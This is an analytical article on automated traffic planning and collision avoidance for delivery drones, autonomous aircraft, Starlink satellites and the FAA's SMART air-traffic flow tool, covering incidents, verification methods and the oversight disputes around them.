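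In January and February 2026, the delivery companies Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace at two places near Dallas and reported no airspace conflicts (Unmanned Airspace, *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service*, 2026). At one of these places, a Wing site was only 1.36 miles from the center of Flytrex's delivery area. Both companies flew on 30 of 31 active days (McNabb, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, 2026).

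If each delivery counts as an independent trial, zero conflicts in 8,000 deliveries means, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 1 in 2,700. But the system refuses overlapping plans, so the figure mainly shows that the software worked. Better evidence of safety would be how often drones left their boxes and how close they came to each other. The companies also did not report how many flights had to be replanned, which would show how much the margins reduced capacity.

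In field tests, the FAA found gaps in how companies had implemented the ASTM standard, including how they monitored whether flights as a group kept to their plans (*UFT Final Report*). ASTM limits the standard's safety case to strategic deconfliction.

Europe calls its system U-space. As of May 2026, the European Union had only one fully certified U-space area in operation, at San Salvo in Italy, which opened on January 1, 2026, according to *Airspace World 2026* (Butterworth-Hayes, 2026). Its designers built it for Amazon's deliveries, but Amazon withdrew a few days before the launch. Eleven other drone companies have joined, but their traffic is lighter and made up of separate trips, so the system has not faced the bursts of requests that a delivery hub produces. It also has no way to record whether an authorized flight took place, so nobody can calculate an incident rate per flight from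 its records.

### The crane in Tolleson

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire. The NTSB (2025) gives the times for the first drone, and the NTSB (2025) report on the second completes the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew makes its morning rooftop scan and finds no obstruction |
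| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58 | It hits the crane while the crane operator is examining the first strike |
| About midday | Next scheduled scan |

The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane reached about 197 feet. The crane operator estimated that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet, lower than the first drone's recorded height. Even if the drones had held exactly 200 feet, they would have cleared the crane by only about three feet, which is not a safe distance.

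The route was presumably clear when Amazon scanned it. The fault was that the planner's map was nearly three hours old. With scans at 07:00 and noon, a new obstacle can go unnoticed for up to five hours. If cranes went up at random times between the scans, they would go unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. But crews often raise cranes early in the working day, shortly after the first scan, so the typical delay is probably longer.

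Strategic deconfliction could not have helped, because it compares aircraft flight plans and the obstacle was a crane. The first drone's data stopped seven minutes before the second drone left, so a simpler rule that closed a route after any unexplained loss of contact could have prevented the second collision. The NTSB's factual reports do not give a probable cause or explain why the drones' own sensors failed to prevent the collisions.

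Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and announced that they would resume the day after (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The company said it had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and had added closer visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes (Fox Business, *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*). More inspections shorten the time during which the map is wrong. However, Amazon's finding of no fault is convincing only if the "supporting technology" does not include the process that keeps the map up to date.

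### A tree with the wrong height

A later accident shows that an obstacle can be mapped in the wrong place. On March 17, 2026, a Pyka Pelican Cargo, an unmanned cargo plane, hit a tree while landing itself on a test flight in West Virginia. It then struck a power line and broke up on the ground.

According to the NTSB (2026), staff had measured the nearby treetops as 46 feet above the runway, which was higher than the ground where the trees stood. The planning software treated that figure as each tree's height above the ground beneath it. If that ground was 10 feet below the runway, for example, the treetops would have been 10 feet higher than the software assumed. Staff had also missed a tree about 15 feet taller than its neighbors. The NTSB named the wrong height as the probable cause.

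The crew had flown several passes to check the approach and had posted an observer beside what they thought was the tallest obstacle. These checks did not reveal the error, and the aircraft had no sensor to detect obstacles. A program that compared the entered heights with independent terrain and surface data might have caught the error before the flight.

### Search-and-track missions and ICAROUS

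Researchers have also used planners for missions in which the route is uncertain. In a search-and-track mission, a drone follows a target, such as a car, and has to find it again after losing sight of it. Sara Bernardini, Maria Fox and Derek Long treated the search as a temporal planning problem. Simple control rules steer the drone while it can see the target. If the target stays out of sight for too long, a planner chooses a sequence of search patterns, such as spirals over a junction or parallel lines over a village.

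Each pattern is useful only for a limited time. If the car could reach a bridge between 5 and 10 minutes after the drone lost it, searching there at minute 15 is pointless. The planner therefore weighs the chance of finding the car at each place against the flying time between places. The researchers tested the strategy mainly in simulation, but also ran a version on a cheap quadcopter, the Parrot AR.Drone. That test can show that the software works on real hardware, but not how often a larger aircraft would find a car over many kilometers of road.

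NASA's ICAROUS software combines route planning with programs that keep a drone inside a permitted area and away from other aircraft. Its detect-and-avoid program calculates which headings, speeds and heights would bring the drone too close to another aircraft. If the planned path becomes unsafe, ICAROUS steers around the hazard and then returns to the mission. NASA researchers used a theorem prover to verify ICAROUS's core algorithms.

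NASA has flown ICAROUS on small drones at test sites, sometimes with simulated aircraft as the intruders. With a simulated intruder, researchers can test the drone's real response without risking a collision, but not whether the drone's sensors would have detected a real aircraft. The researchers relied on simulation to test large numbers of encounters with varied sensor errors.

### Checking decisions against the Rules of the Air

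Pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, for example by turning right when another aircraft approaches head-on. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues asked whether a drone's executive would follow these rules too. The executive chose the phase of flight, such as taxiing or emergency avoidance, and requested routes from a separate planner. They wrote 23 properties, eight based on UK rules and 15 on airmanship, the good practice that experts expect of a pilot.

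| Properties | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Start emergency avoidance after detecting an intruder | Rules |
| 4 | Taxi, line up and take off only with clearance | Rules |
| 5–6 | React to alerts about the 500-foot and 1,000-foot limits | Rules |
| 7 | Stay on the ground if the destination has poor weather and is out of radio contact | Rules |
| 8–14 | Keep checking controllers' messages, the collision sensor, the environment, fuel, position, the planner and the drone's health | Airmanship |
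| 15–16 | Pursue the mission until it is complete, then stop | Airmanship |
| 17–19 | Know the fuel level before taxiing, cruising and approaching | Airmanship |
| 20–21 | Divert around newly closed airspace | Airmanship |
| 22 | Never fly within 500 feet of another aircraft | Rules |
| 23 | Delete old fuel readings | Airmanship |

Their model checker ran the executive's actual program and explored its possible branches, so they didn't have to rewrite the code by hand as a smaller model, a weakness of the 1997 study of the Remote Agent. For most properties, they modeled the outside world only as messages, such as "intruder detected", with no positions or speeds.

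The first three properties share one formula, where □ again means "always" and ◇ "eventually":

$$\Box\,(\text{intruder believed}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{avoidance phase believed})$$

The formula doesn't specify a right turn. Webster and colleagues assume that the planner will produce a suitable route and that the flight controls will follow it. The formula also sets no deadline, so the property would still hold if the executive reacted only after a collision.

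Checking Property 22 required real distances, so the researchers added a simple model of two aircraft meeting head-on at the same height. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the first version of the model, but 820 feet apart in a detailed flight simulator. The first version let the drone change heading instantly. With a realistic turning rate, the model's distance fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator.

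The property held for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one meter. However, if the model overstates separation by 109 feet, a computed separation between 500 and 609 feet could actually be a violation. The check also covered only one type of encounter.

The most useful result was a bug found by checking Property 23. The executive received new fuel readings at three points in the flight but deleted the old reading at only two. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which the drone had too little fuel. Simulated flights had not revealed the bug because the drone always had plenty of fuel. The model checker found it in under six minutes. After the fix, a check lasting about two hours found no error.

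All these flights were simulated, and the proofs assume accurate sensors. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an earlier paper by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, used the model checker PRISM to examine a sensor that missed 5% of approaching aircraft. With such a sensor, the analysis has to work out how often the drone turns right, rather than prove that it always does.

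For a real flight, the 23 properties would show that the executive makes the required decisions if its information is correct and the other systems work correctly. Property 5 concerns the rule against flying within 500 feet of a structure, but it requires action only after an alert. If a drone's sensors never reported a crane, the drone could fly into it without violating the property.

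## Satellites that plan their own collision avoidance

Satellite operators cannot reserve an orbit the way the drone operators near Dallas reserve airspace before take-off. Satellites share low orbit with debris that cannot steer, and two objects can collide at more than 10 km/s. SpaceX operates more than 11,000 Starlink internet satellites, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Software on board each working Starlink satellite plans when and how to dodge.

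### From tracking data to a maneuver

Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, describe the usual chain:

1. **Tracking.** Sensors measure where objects are, and software estimates their orbits and the likely error. Operators add predicted paths for their own satellites, including planned maneuvers.
2. **Screening.** Every eight hours, the US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron compares these paths. It sends operators a message about each conjunction (predicted close approach), with both objects' positions, velocities and uncertainties.
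3. **Assessment.** The operator calculates the probability of a collision.
4. **Decision.** If the probability exceeds a threshold, often 1 in 10,000, the operator prepares to move.
5. **Maneuver.** The operator plans a thruster burn, checks that the new path creates no other dangerous conjunction, and carries it out.

Even a successful burn only lowers the estimated probability, as *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) points out. It does not guarantee a miss.

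### The probability of a collision

Let *d* be the predicted distance between the objects' centers at the closest approach, and *R* the sum of their radii. They collide if the real distance is less than *R*. In the simplest case, the error in the prediction has the same standard deviation σ in both directions across their relative motion. If *R* is much smaller than σ, the probability is roughly the area of the target, π*R*², times the probability density at distance *d*:

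$$P\approx \pi R^2\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}=\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

For *R* = 10 m and *d* = 200 m, the result depends on σ as follows:

| σ (m) | *R*²/2σ² | exp(−*d*²/2σ²) | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 7 in 1,000,000 |
| 141 | 0.0025 | 0.37 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 0.00125 | 0.61 | 8 in 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000125 | 0.995 | 1 in 100,000 |

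The first and last rows both give a low probability, but for opposite reasons. With σ = 50 m, the data are good enough to show that a collision is very unlikely. With σ = 2,000 m, the other object could be almost anywhere within several kilometers, so the chance that it is in any one small spot is low. Poorer data can therefore make a risk look smaller. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would move the satellite in the third case but not in the fourth, although nothing suggests that the fourth is safer.

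If σ is above about 710 m, the calculated collision probability stays below a threshold of 1 in 10,000 even for a predicted direct hit (*d* = 0). With Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million, this happens only if σ is above about 13 km. A low threshold therefore gives some protection against poor data, but it leads to many more maneuvers.

The probability of a collision also depends on the size of the satellites. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) puts *R* at 29 m for two Starlink V2 mini satellites because of their long solar panels. With that value, every probability in the table would be about eight times higher.

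### What a Starlink satellite does by itself

According to Hejduk and colleagues, a Starlink satellite predicts its path for the next 48 hours about once every ten minutes. If it would drift out of its assigned position, its planner adds one or more burns. The planner then compares the path with the conjunction messages uploaded from the ground. If the collision risk is too high, it changes the path and checks again until the risk is within the limit, then sends the plan to the ground.

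The conjunction messages cover a large volume around the expected path, so the satellite also has data on objects it might meet after a maneuver. Routine changes to the plan must be made at least 12 hours ahead, or 3 hours for satellites that are climbing or descending. After that cutoff, only the collision-avoidance software can change the plan.

| Link in the chain | Starlink | ESA's Aeolus satellite in 2019 |
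|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Space Force sensors; cameras on the satellites | US Air Force |
| Screening | Computers on the ground | US Air Force |
| Probability | On board | Specialists on the ground |
| Decision | On board | Staff |
| Planning the burn | On board | Staff |
| Agreement with other operators | Staff, standing agreements or a shared computer service | Staff, by email |

According to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026), software calculates efficient burns for most operators, but people still set the constraints and approve the result.

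### Maneuver counts

SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December 1, 2025 and May 31, 2026, about one every 76 seconds. Its first-generation satellites averaged 36 maneuvers a year each, and its second-generation satellites averaged 46. The satellites move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, and SpaceX also applies criteria based on predicted distance.

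| Half-year | Starlink maneuvers |
|---|---|
| December 2021–May 2022 | 6,873 |
| June–November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024–May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June–November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025–May 2026 | 207,152 |

The earlier figures come from *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit*, Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025). The fleet grew, and SpaceX lowered its threshold from the 1 in 100,000 it used in 2021, so the later counts include many passes it would once have ignored. The thirtyfold rise therefore does not mean that orbit has become thirty times as dangerous.

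Most of these maneuvers also responded to very small risks. If each had removed a risk of 3 in 10 million, the 207,152 maneuvers together would have prevented 0.06 collisions on average. The true figure is probably higher, because some risks were well above the threshold.

*An Orbital House of Cards* estimates that if all satellites stopped maneuvering, there would be a 15% chance within 24 hours that a Starlink satellite and another object would pass close enough to cause a collision. This figure does not measure the benefit of collision avoidance alone, because the scenario also stops the routine burns that keep satellites in their assigned positions.

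### When the data arrive too late

SpaceX also has to report each case in which a satellite did not reduce a risk as intended. There were 22 in the latest half-year:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening | 5 |
| Outage of the website that delivers conjunction messages | 3 |
| Inaccurate or missing path from the operator of a maneuvering satellite | 2 |

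Three of the five cases with new satellites involved a single launch by the Chinese company CAS Space on December 10, 2025. The Space Force can take from a day to several weeks to catalog and screen new satellites. SpaceX limits the collision risk by releasing its own at about 300 km, below most other traffic.

According to SpaceX, the planner caused none of the 22 failures, which came from problems with the information it relied on. The same was true of the delivery drones that hit a crane in Arizona. However, SpaceX can count only the encounters it knows about, so its report would miss any that involved objects too small to track.

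### Two satellites that dodge into each other

Debris follows a fairly predictable path, but another satellite may also maneuver. If two satellites are about to meet at the same height and each planner raises its own satellite by 350 m, they will still meet at the same height. Airliners' collision avoidance systems coordinate with each other to prevent this, but satellites of different operators generally have no link for doing so.

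Hejduk and colleagues argue that the important question is whether other operators can learn a satellite's decision in time, and that it matters little whether the calculations run on board or on the ground. A Starlink satellite in its working orbit typically moves within about five hours of settling on a plan, so the burn may be over before the next screening, which runs every eight hours. If the other satellite plans just as quickly, neither operator can know what the other is about to do. An agreement that one side always dodges can still fail if the other satellite makes a routine burn at the same time.

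Hejduk and colleagues cite the 2009 collision between an Iridium satellite and the Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 as a precedent. It is a poor one because Cosmos 2251 was defunct and could not have moved out of the way.

NASA and SpaceX avoid the problem with a fixed division of duties. SpaceX makes all the avoidance maneuvers, while NASA announces its own burns at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to the announced path. This works, but it means NASA can't change course at short notice, and two fast-moving automated fleets could not both accept that restriction.

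### Aeolus, 2019

The European Space Agency (ESA) first had to dodge a satellite from a large constellation on September 2, 2019. ESA (2019) and SpaceX's statement, which SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver* quotes, give the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 28 | ESA contacts SpaceX. The risk is about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX has no plan to move |
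| August 29 | The risk passes ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
| September 1 | The risk is about 1 in 1,000, and ESA decides to move |
| September 2, 10:14–10:18 UTC | Aeolus fires its thrusters to climb 350 m |
| September 2, 11:02 UTC | Predicted time of the conjunction |

A news report claimed that SpaceX had "refused" to move its satellite. SpaceX said that a bug in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing messages about the higher risk, and that it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which of them should move. ESA's account fits this explanation, since SpaceX declined to move while the risk was still low. ESA also said that nobody was at fault.

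The onboard planner played no part. *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*, in The Space Review, explains that SpaceX used automatic avoidance only in working orbits at the time and had switched it off on this satellite, which was testing its engine at a lower altitude. The failure was in communication between people, though knowing early that the Starlink satellite would stay on its path helped ESA plan its own burn.

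### OneWeb, 2021

In the next well-known case, the automatic system was working, but OneWeb and SpaceX still disagree about what happened. In late March 2021, a new OneWeb internet satellite was climbing through the orbits of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The Space Force warned that it might pass close to one of them on April 3. SpaceNews reports both companies' accounts, and SpaceX (2021) gives its own chronology in a filing to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

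| Question | OneWeb | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| How high was the risk? | A predicted distance of 60 m and a 1.3% chance of collision | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, according to valid warnings |
| Why was the automatic system off? | SpaceX said that it could do nothing to avoid a collision, and switched it off | OneWeb asked SpaceX to switch it off so that OneWeb could maneuver |
| Was it a close call? | Yes; OneWeb had to move | No; the risk had fallen below the threshold before OneWeb moved |
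| Did OneWeb take back its story? | No, it stands by the story | OneWeb offered to, in a meeting with the FCC |

SpaceX's version is more convincing on the second question, because SpaceX gives the times of two calls on April 2 and because OneWeb's spokesman first told The Verge that SpaceX disabled the system to let OneWeb maneuver safely. SpaceX also says that it offered to move its satellite manually, but that OneWeb needed more time to plan and did not want to wait for better data.

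The dispute about the risk is over the size of σ. SpaceX says OneWeb admitted that its data understated the uncertainty. With *R* = 10 m, a predicted distance of 60 m gives a probability of about 1% if σ is 50 m, but only 0.02% if σ is 500 m. The lower figure alone would not have been reassuring, because a large σ can make the probability low even when the danger is real. SpaceX's stronger evidence is that the probability estimates kept falling as new tracking data arrived.

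The satellites passed about 1,100 m apart. That distance includes the effect of OneWeb's burn, so it does not show whether the maneuver was necessary.

By both accounts, OneWeb could plan its burn safely only after the other satellite's planner was turned off. Arranging this took two calls and several emails over two days, which might work for a few encounters a year but not for thousands. OneWeb later proposed that the FCC prohibit SpaceX from relying on automation alone.

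### Testing coordination with NASA's Starling

The four small satellites of NASA's Starling mission plan their own maneuvers and fly close enough to part of the Starlink constellation to cause frequent conjunctions. NASA and SpaceX used the mission to develop a faster way to coordinate. Each operator sends its predicted paths to a central computer, which should report any conjunction in less than a minute. A shared board then shows whether either operator has claimed or refused responsibility for moving. Once one operator claims responsibility, the other should keep to its announced path.

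The designers first considered rejecting any new path that came too close to one already on file, much as drone operators reserve airspace. They found two problems with this. Changes in the upper atmosphere can put a previously safe path in conflict with another, and whichever operator next sends an update then has to move its satellite. Operators could also avoid work by updating less often, which would make everyone's data worse.

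Claiming responsibility can also be unfair. If one operator has to decide 24 hours ahead and the other can wait until 12 hours ahead, the second can let the first move. Hejduk and colleagues leave that problem to the agencies that license satellites, which could check the record of who moved.

For the test, the teams planned to lower the threshold so that harmless passes would count as conjunctions. People could stop the system at any time and would handle any serious conjunction manually. In March 2025, NASA reported that Starling had accepted responsibility for a maneuver through the service, then planned it and carried it out, resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite.

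The test shows that the exchange can work in orbit when one side gives way. NASA did not report how many encounters it included or how often the system failed. Coordination is harder when both operators claim responsibility at once, or when one changes its satellite's path after the other has claimed responsibility.

### Who has to move

No binding rule decides which satellite must move. The law firm CMS notes that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains nothing about right of way. Operators have agreed on voluntary rules instead. SpaceNews reported that the Space Safety Coalition published a set in April 2023 that divides objects into five classes, including crewed spacecraft and satellites with automated avoidance. In general, the smaller and more maneuverable object moves. But two objects in the same class may need special coordination, according to IET's *New guidelines published to tackle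 the problem of space junk*, so the rules help least when both satellites are automated.

SpaceX, Amazon Leo, Iridium and Eutelsat, which now owns OneWeb, signed AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026). The document normally makes a satellite passing through another's orbit responsible for avoiding a collision. It recommends that operators who expect repeated close approaches agree on a procedure before launch. It also recommends that operators publish predicted paths with realistic uncertainties, which OneWeb's data had lacked.

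SpaceX uses a variant that divides responsibility by time. The passing satellite can move first, well in advance. If it does nothing or moves too little, the Starlink satellite can still dodge shortly before the conjunction. This works only because the Starlink satellite can react later than the other one. Outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest half-year, so Starlink usually gives way.

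None of these rules helps if an operator moves a satellite without telling anyone. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and a satellite whose operator did not share its path. Until five hours before their closest approach, the two were due to pass about 9,000 m apart. Then the other satellite maneuvered, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 m. SpaceX detected the change with star trackers, small cameras that its satellites normally use to measure their orientation. The Starlink satellite planned a dodge within an hour.

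SpaceX argues that slower screening or required human approval might have led to failure. That is plausible, since five hours is less than one Space Force screening cycle, though SpaceX was also promoting its own tracking service. It has since offered the data free to operators who share their satellites' paths. As of October 2026, only about half of the operators of some 650 other maneuvering satellites shared them, according to WFTV. Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of an unannounced maneuver.

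## Planning air traffic flows hours ahead

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) coordinates airline traffic over the United States, whereas no single authority coordinates traffic in orbit. The agency says its command center in Warrenton, Virginia, handles up to 50,000 flights a day, with 5,000 aircraft in the air at the busiest times. The center is responsible for flow management, which means keeping the traffic in each part of the airspace within what the controllers there can handle. Flow managers work hours before the controllers who keep aircraft apart minute by minute, often with aircraft still at the gate.

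### Demand and capacity

Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, each with its own small team. Flow management has three steps:

1. Predict when each flight will enter each sector, using schedules, flight plans, current positions and winds.
2. Count the flights in each sector for each quarter hour and compare the count with the sector's capacity. Capacity falls when storms block part of the sector or the team is short of staff.
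3. If the count is too high, delay some flights or send them around the sector.

The third step is an optimization problem. Each flight *f* has several options *p*, such as "leave on time by the northern route" or "leave 15 minutes late by the usual route". The variable *x* is 1 if the planner picks that option and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* is the option's cost in delay and fuel. The planner looks for

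$$\min\sum_f\sum_p c_{fp}\,x_{fp}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_p x_{fp}=1,\qquad \sum_f\sum_p a_{fpst}\,x_{fp}\le K_{st}$$

The first condition gives every flight exactly one option. In the second, *a* is 1 if the option puts the flight in sector *s* during quarter hour *t*, and *K* is that sector's capacity at that time. Ten options for each of 50,000 flights make 500,000 yes-or-no choices.

There are too many combinations for any computer to try them all. A common method, branch and bound, starts with an easier problem in which flights can be split, for example half on each of two routes. Solving it gives a lower limit on the total cost. The program then fixes flights to a single option each, a few at a time, and drops any group of plans whose lower limit is worse than the cost of the best complete plan found so far.

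### Fifteen aircraft for twelve places

Suppose a sector can take 12 aircraft in a quarter hour and the forecast shows 15 between 10:00 and 10:15. Twelve are already in the air, and flights A, B and C are still at their gates. The forecast is 11 aircraft for 10:15 to 10:30, which leaves one place, and 9 for 10:30 to 10:45, which leaves three. A neighboring sector has room for one more flight.

| Flight | Due in the sector | Delay if it enters at 10:15 (min) | Delay if it enters at 10:30 (min) | Delay if it goes around (min) |
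|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:13 | 2 | 17 | 9 |
| B | 10:11 | 4 | 19 | 6 |
| C | 10:08 | 7 | 22 | 12 |

Two plans achieve the lowest possible total delay, 30 minutes. B goes around in both. Either A waits 2 minutes and C waits 22, or A waits 17 and C waits 7. Squaring each delay before adding gives more weight to long delays, which make passengers miss connections. By that measure the second plan is better (374 against 524). The choice of formula therefore determines which airline's passengers wait longest.

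Now suppose the second plan is in force and headwinds slow three of the airborne flights, so that they enter after 10:15.

| Quarter hour | Forecast | Actual traffic without the plan | Actual traffic with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:15 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 10:15–10:30 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| 10:30–10:45 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The plan delayed three flights and produced a higher peak than doing nothing would have.

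Timing errors matter even when early and late arrivals balance out. Suppose managers fill every quarter hour to its capacity of 12 flights, and each flight has an 80% chance of arriving in its planned quarter hour, a 10% chance of arriving in the one before, and a 10% chance of arriving in the one after. The average is still 12, but about 40% of quarter hours will have more than 12 flights, and about 11% will have at least 15. If managers plan for only 10, the share above 12 falls to about 9%, but they give up a sixth of the capacity.

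Waiting for a better forecast reduces these errors but also removes options. A flight at the gate can wait without burning much fuel, while one in the air has to circle, slow down or take a detour.

### What SMART does

FAA head Bryan Bedford thinks controllers keep flights safe but the system is inefficient, partly because no FAA facility can see the whole national airspace in one picture (OPB, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026). In June 2026, the agency chose the startup Air Space Intelligence to change this. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years (Shepardson, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, 2026). The company beat two larger competitors, Palantir and Thales (The Star, *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool*, 2026).

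FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the two systems the contract covers. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will be the command center's new data system and will estimate traffic and capacity limits from flight plans, airline schedules and live positions. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) uses such data to coordinate schedules and routes before departure. Currently, staff often have to gather weather and airport capacity data from several screens and spreadsheets.

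Pope and Shepardson give the chain from data to decision:

| Who | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| SMART software | About 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing | Forecasts of congestion; scheduling recommendations |
| FAA specialists at the SMART center in Washington | The software's forecasts and recommendations | Recommendations they consider worth passing on |
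| Command center in Warrenton | The specialists' recommendations | Recommendations for each facility affected |
| Local managers | The command center's recommendations | Acceptance or refusal |

Controllers then handle the resulting traffic. The command center can recommend that a flight go around a busy sector, but SMART does not send instructions to the flight's pilot.

The FAA began limited operations of SMART on September 21, 2026, with flights at the three main airports around Washington. It planned to use SMART first to reschedule flights canceled because of bad weather, and later to coordinate routes and departure times more widely. On November 10, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, the facilities that manage traffic between airports.

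The FAA also says the two systems will find delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance". That is plausible for delays caused by airlines scheduling too many flights in the same hour, but not for those caused by a particular thunderstorm, so much of the day's replanning will still have to happen within hours of departure.

### The savings on 180 flights

Pope reports that in its November announcement, the FAA credited SMART with contributing to 180 reroutes, or fewer than four a day over 50 days. Each flight saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel, for a total of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

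The announcement doesn't include the baseline used to calculate these averages. The FAA could have compared each new route with the original flight plan, with similar flights on other days, or with a forecast of how long the flight would have waited in congestion. The last comparison would depend on the accuracy of SMART's own forecast. Managers might also have rerouted some of the 180 flights without the tool.

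The savings figures cover only rerouted flights, so they miss any delay that rerouting caused to other flights. In the example above, moving three flights made the next quarter hour busier, which could have delayed others. A fair test would compare total delay on days with and without SMART in similar weather, or alternate between the two as the glider team did in the North Sea.

Because minutes and gallons don't measure safety either, it would be more useful to know how often sectors exceeded their capacity, how far off the forecasts were, and how often and why local managers refused a recommendation. The FAA does not seem to have published any of these figures.

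### The dispute over testing

On October 9, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that some frontline staff had learned of the launch only days before or not at all. Their questions included:

- whether the FAA had completed and signed its usual safety risk document, and whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date;
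- which AI models SMART uses, and how well they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage;
- what training staff had received, and how much weight they should give the recommendations;
- whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records this;
- what would count as success in the 90-day evaluation that was to come before nationwide use.

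A 90-day evaluation starting on September 21 would have ended on December 20, but the FAA announced the nationwide extension after 50 days. It may have had enough evidence by then, but it published no criteria that would show this. Daleo (2026), in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*, had reported a plan for gradual expansion by 2027.

Twenty-three Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on October 13 to review how the FAA had assessed the risks. They worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). Hallucination usually means that a language model makes up facts, and nothing public shows that SMART uses a language model to produce its forecasts. An ordinary forecasting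 error, such as predicting a storm an hour too early, seems more likely.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, told Daleo's magazine that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, said he had learned that controllers received no training before the launch. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a later talk with Bedford eased some of his concerns, but that he still signed the October letter.

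The FAA's main defense is that people make every decision. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace. This addresses the fear that software might direct aircraft, but not the questions about accuracy and training. Controllers are not the tool's main users, but their union's absence still matters because they know best how much traffic a sector can handle in bad weather.

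Three days after the nationwide extension, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. A telecommunications failure had disrupted radar and communications while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fiber, according to *FAA Ground Stop* (Cartwright, 2026). The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). That explanation is convincing, and no public evidence contradicts it.

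Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on November 24. They said they had received no substantive information showing that the FAA had validated SMART, and asked what would keep air traffic control reliable if it failed. They also raised reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. The agency declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. The lawmakers set a deadline of November 30, but no reply seems to have been made public by early December.

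The FAA has said publicly that SMART uses AI, predictive modeling and a cloud-based platform, but not what the software minimizes, how it estimates capacity or how it handles uncertain forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether SMART searches for the best combination of changes, as in the optimization problem above, or mainly forecasts congestion and suggests changes one flight at a time. They also can't tell whether the FAA has a thorough but unpublished safety assessment.

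### How a planning tool can affect safety

SMART influences how many aircraft each controller has to separate, though it does not separate them itself. If a forecast is wrong, a sector can get 15 aircraft when its team expected 12. Controllers can slow aircraft or turn them away, but each instruction adds to their work when they are already busy.

A planner can also make many related errors at once. When individual managers misjudge a storm, they often do so in different ways, so some of their errors cancel out. But if a national tool predicts that the storm will move north, it may send dozens of flights south. If the storm turns south instead, those flights will all arrive in the same few sectors and need new routes at the same time.

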